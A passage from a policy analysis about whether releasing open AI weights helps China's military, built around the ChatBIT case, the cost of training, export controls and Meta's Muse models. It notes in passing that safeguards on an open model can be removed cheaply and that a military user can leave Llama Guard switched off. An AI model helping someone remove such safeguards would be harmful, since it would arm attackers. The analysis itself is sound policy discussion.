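The timing of the switch is less certain. Llama appears mostly in papers and patents, and DeepSeek mostly in tenders. Many PLA buyers require domestic technology, while researchers writing papers need not, so some of the apparent change could come from comparing different kinds of document. The contractor DataExa allows a cleaner comparison because it is one company working on one product. In October 2023 it said the platform behind its military model combined ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. A month later its promotional video showed the intelligence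 chatbot running on ChatGLM, and by September 2024 it was applying for a patent based on Qwen. For DataExa at least, Chinese models were good enough to build on well before DeepSeek's rise.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Haver cites the ChatBIT paper and Cheung's 2024 article about it, and Reuters based its distillation story largely on Jamestown's research. All the researchers depend on what Chinese institutions choose to publish, and Cheung estimates that papers appear one or two years after the work is done. Those institutions have a political reason to advertise their use of DeepSeek and keep quiet about American models, so the public record may understate how much they still use American models.

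Nobody has traced a tender to a system that soldiers use. Reuters could not find out whether a supplier had delivered the AI-powered robot dogs that the PLA asked for in November 2024. The closest thing to evidence of regular use in Haver's study comes from a seller, the Chinese software company TRS, which told its shareholders that customers for its intelligence model included two PLA universities and "multiple defense departments".

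## Does open release help a rival?

People who cite ChatBIT against open release rely on an argument with four steps, although they seldom spell all of them out:

1. A licence cannot stop a foreign military that has a model's weights from using them.
2. Foreign militaries do use released models.
3. Those models give them abilities that they would otherwise lack or get later.
4. This harm outweighs what the releasing country gains from open release.

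ChatBIT is strong evidence that licences don't prevent the uses they prohibit. It is also evidence that military researchers work with released models, though not that soldiers rely on them. It is weak evidence that China gained anything it would otherwise have lacked, because the researchers never compared Llama with a Chinese base model. It has no bearing on what the United States gains from releasing models, which is the subject of much of the disagreement.

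### Whether anyone can keep China out

Cheung called the restrictions in Llama's licence "paper tigers" because Meta cannot enforce them against the PLA. Few people on either side dispute this, but they draw different conclusions. Cheung wanted stronger oversight of open models, without saying what form it should take. William Hannas, the Georgetown analyst, told Pomfret and Pang that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar". His research centre had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published work related to general AI. If Hannas is right, restricting open release would deprive the United States of the benefits of openness and deny China very little.

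However, Hannas was talking about scientific collaboration, which spreads know-how more easily than it spreads weights. A Chinese scientist can learn a training method from an American colleague but lack the chips to use it. Hannas's objection is therefore strong for a model like Llama 13B, which many laboratories could have trained, and weaker for one that only a few companies can afford to train.

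Mark Zuckerberg made a different case in a July 2024 essay published with Llama 3.1. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights, and that startups, universities and small businesses would miss out. Theft is a real risk, but a company can make it harder, whereas anyone can download an open model. His better argument, quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, was that releasing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models". The marginal benefit to a rival is what it gains beyond its next-best available model, and this is small only while several competing developers have similarly capable models.

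### What Llama 13B saved

The figures that LMSYS published for Vicuna allow a rough estimate of what the Llama weights were worth. They put the original training of Llama 13B at 135,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one graphics processor, and their own fine-tuning at about $300. They gave no price for the original training, but at an assumed $2 an hour:

135,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $270,000

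Anyone who started from Llama therefore saved roughly $270,000. That excludes salaries, data collection and failed attempts, but even ten times as much, $2.7 million, would be trivial for a state.

Training a model like Llama 13B from scratch is not trivial for a university group. LMSYS trained Vicuna on eight processors, which would have needed nearly two years to do the original training of Llama 13B. A government with a thousand similar processors could have finished in under six days, if the work divided evenly. Llama probably gave the ChatBIT team a model it could not have trained itself, though China as a whole could have trained one.

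The saving shrinks further if a free substitute exists. In July and September 2023, the Chinese companies Baichuan and Alibaba released the weights of models with 13 and 14 billion parameters, respectively, both trained on much more Chinese text than Llama was. A Chinese team had good reason to choose Llama as a base model in the spring of 2023, but a team starting when the ChatBIT paper came out in 2024 would have had less reason to choose it.

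Critics of open release can fairly reply that the Chinese substitutes owed something to Llama. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama and its architecture. If Llama helped them catch up sooner, pointing to their later models understates what Meta gave away. How much depends on what they took. A laboratory that started from the weights skipped most of the training, while one that copied only the architecture, the design of the network, avoided some trial and error but still had to pay for the training. Meta had described the architecture in a research paper, so keeping the weights private would not have kept the design secret. It is unclear how many months Llama saved these laboratories, so neither side can settle the point.

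### A frontier model and scarce chips

Samuel Hammond made the strongest case against open release in the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), published four days after the Reuters story. He thought ChatBIT was no great concern, because Llama 13B was "not particularly powerful" and China had largely caught up with the GPT-4 generation of models. He worried about Meta's commitment to keep releasing bigger models indefinitely. He expected the next generation to be powerful at cyberattack and biology, and it would need thousands of the latest chips, which American export controls were making hard for China to get. If Meta published the weights of such a model, China could jump to the state of the art "overnight".

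(Hammond also wrote that the PLA had "deployed" a Llama-based model at least five months before Meta's exception for American agencies. This goes beyond the Reuters report, which found that the researchers had not said whether ChatBIT was in service.)

His argument works because China's access to chips is limited. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released when he was writing, took about 31 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train, according to Meta's documentation. At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, which a state can easily afford. But money is little help to a buyer who cannot get enough chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. The training would take about 80 days on 16,000 H100s but about 21 months on 2,000, and nobody could use the chips for anything else in the meantime. A country short of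 chips would therefore save mostly time by downloading the finished weights.

Downloading a model doesn't completely remove the chip shortage, because running the model also takes chips. An army that wanted thousands of copies working at once would need many chips, but a small unit would not. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers.

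Hammond expected export controls to widen the gap with China until the United States had a "formidable lead". So far the lead looks more modest. Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony in April 2026 that people in the field generally put China about seven months behind. On that estimate, an American company that released its best model today would save China about seven months.

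Seven months can matter a lot in cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote in November 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Their source was an American developer, which had found the model comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. The committees added that a user could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

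Both sides can use this example. Keeping Mythos Preview closed delayed a rival by only about five months. But if its developer had published the weights, PLA hackers would have had a tool that no Chinese open model could match for those five months, and American defenders would have had five months less to prepare. Hammond feared this kind of harm, but ChatBIT is not an example of it.

### Chinese and American open models since 2024

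In practice, American companies have not released anything that far ahead. According to Hammond, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 rivalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most benchmarks by late 2024, and he thought China could probably build something close to Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, written in response to the Reuters story, noted that some Chinese models were in the top ten of a popular chatbot ranking, whereas the first Llama was "ancient by AI standards".

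Meta then became less open. On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, without releasing the weights, a change of strategy that *Life After Llama* describes. Meta partly reversed this change in August, when Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open models and the company released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta had distilled them from Muse Spark and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open that version too.

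Meta released the promised weights on 15 October 2026 as Muse Spark Open, and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far, a claim that excludes Chinese models. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* records that it posted the full weights on 27 July. In blind tests by developers, Kimi K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for frontend coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see. That ranking predates Muse Spark Open, so it doesn't show which of the two is better. But a PLA programmer looking for a free coding model already had a very strong one from a domestic supplier eleven weeks before Meta's release.

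Coding is only one use, though. The original Muse Spark did poorly at coding but led on some tests that involve both images and text, which Muse Spark Open also handles. A military institute that wanted to interpret photographs might gain more from it than a programmer would. Testing this would require comparing it with the best Chinese open model on that task.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance. Hammond had asked Meta for something close to this two years earlier. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has also said an independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release meets them. But safety tests of this kind are for detecting severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so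 a tool like ChatBIT, which answers an analyst's questions, would pass easily.

The licences have changed too. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* lists the base model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not forbid any kind of use. In 2024 Meta could say that the PLA was breaking its rules, but it could not say so if a PLA institute fine-tuned Muse Glimmer. Muse Spark Open has a new Muse Model License, which Meta describes as having "limited commercial terms". Meta's announcement does not mention military use, so it is unclear whether the new licence keeps Llama's ban on it. A ban would make little difference to the PLA, but it would matter to an American defence contractor.

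### What the releasing country gains

Just Security makes the fullest case for the benefits of open release. It argues that training a leading model costs so much that many countries can take part in AI only by using open models, and that they will build on whichever ones are good and free. If American companies stop supplying them, Chinese companies will take the market unopposed. The article also cites research suggesting that the Pentagon would benefit from more suppliers and better cybersecurity.

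*Two Loops*, a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes another benefit, which China is already pursuing. As cheap open models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, their use produces real-world data that developers can use to improve later models. But the developer of an open model receives this data only if the user shares it. China's manufacturers may share more than America's would, and China has more factories.

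These arguments are hard to reconcile with the claim that release gives little away. In his August 2026 essay Zuckerberg wrote that American open models should be "the best globally". They would have to be nearly that good to become a world standard, since few people build on a free model when a better one is also free. But the better an American model is than its Chinese competitors, the more the PLA gains by downloading it. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that release gave little away because other models were nearly as good, but that argument would not apply to an American model that was clearly the best.

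A narrow American lead in open models would reduce the conflict between winning users abroad and helping the PLA. Companies abroad would have a reason to choose an American model that was slightly better than the best Chinese one, and the PLA would gain only the small difference, until the next Chinese release. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for something like this when he asks American companies to release open models on a regular, dependable schedule.

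Hsu also reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to some of the country's most advanced models. Such a restriction would strengthen the case for American open releases. Foreign companies would lose their best free option, while the PLA could presumably still use the restricted Chinese models, so an American model would help it no more than it does now.

### How Washington responded

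Michael McCaul used the ChatBIT story to argue for the ENFORCE Act, an export-control bill he had introduced in May 2024. Just Security warned that the bill could effectively stop American developers from releasing weights. Hammond, who favoured controls, said it targeted models that make it substantially easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. By that description, the bill would hardly have covered Llama 13B, so it probably would not have prevented ChatBIT. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

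Hammond also took Meta's lobbying against the bill as a tacit admission that it meant to release dangerous models. That doesn't follow, since a company may oppose a broad power only because it doesn't trust officials to use it narrowly.

In July 2024, before the Reuters story, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had requested in an executive order. The agency assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions but did not rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

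The Biden administration did write an export rule for weights, and it spared open ones. The rule came out in January 2025, ten weeks after the ChatBIT story, and covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department judged that for the time being the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. The threshold was also far above anything in the ChatBIT case. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, which for Llama 13B gives:

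6 × 13 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens ≈ 7.8 × 10²²

The threshold is about 1,300 times that figure. The rule would not have covered even Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, if it had been a closed model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

Federal policy then moved towards active support of open models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models, partly because they could become world standards, and left developers to decide whether to release them. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* points out that China's plan also calls for open models, and describes the American position as a shift away from closed models. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote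 American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

By then, much of the worry in Washington was about American companies using Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) introduced the joint report of 20 November. For that report, the two committees had examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese open models. The chairmen compared these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of their twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The Select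 Committee had publicly noted the ChatBIT story in 2024, and two years later its chairman was asking for more American open models.

The chairmen's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the alarm over ChatBIT. They argue that a country that relies on another's free models becomes dependent on it. If so, a PLA that relied on Llama would have been dependent on Meta. Both fears can be partly right, because a downloaded model is useful at once and nobody can take it back, but dependence begins when the user needs a newer version. Both fears also depend on whether the user has a good alternative. The PLA has several, while the committees found that American companies lack a competitive domestic one at the price they want.

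CNAS (2026) published an argument that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests, and that the United States should act directly to weaken China's AI developers. Zuckerberg also opposed limits on foreign open models and did not think such limits would work.

ChatBIT continued to serve as a warning outside Washington. In *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Annemarie Mugisa Acen called for shared international rules on the military use of open models, early warning of suspicious uses and technical safeguards. She acknowledged that concern in Southeast Asia had not yet led to significant policy responses. Her two examples of safeguards are not encouraging. Llama Guard is a separate program that screens a model's outputs, and a military user can leave it switched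 off. BLOOM's developers released it with restrictions on use, but a month before her paper, Recorded Future had judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used it.
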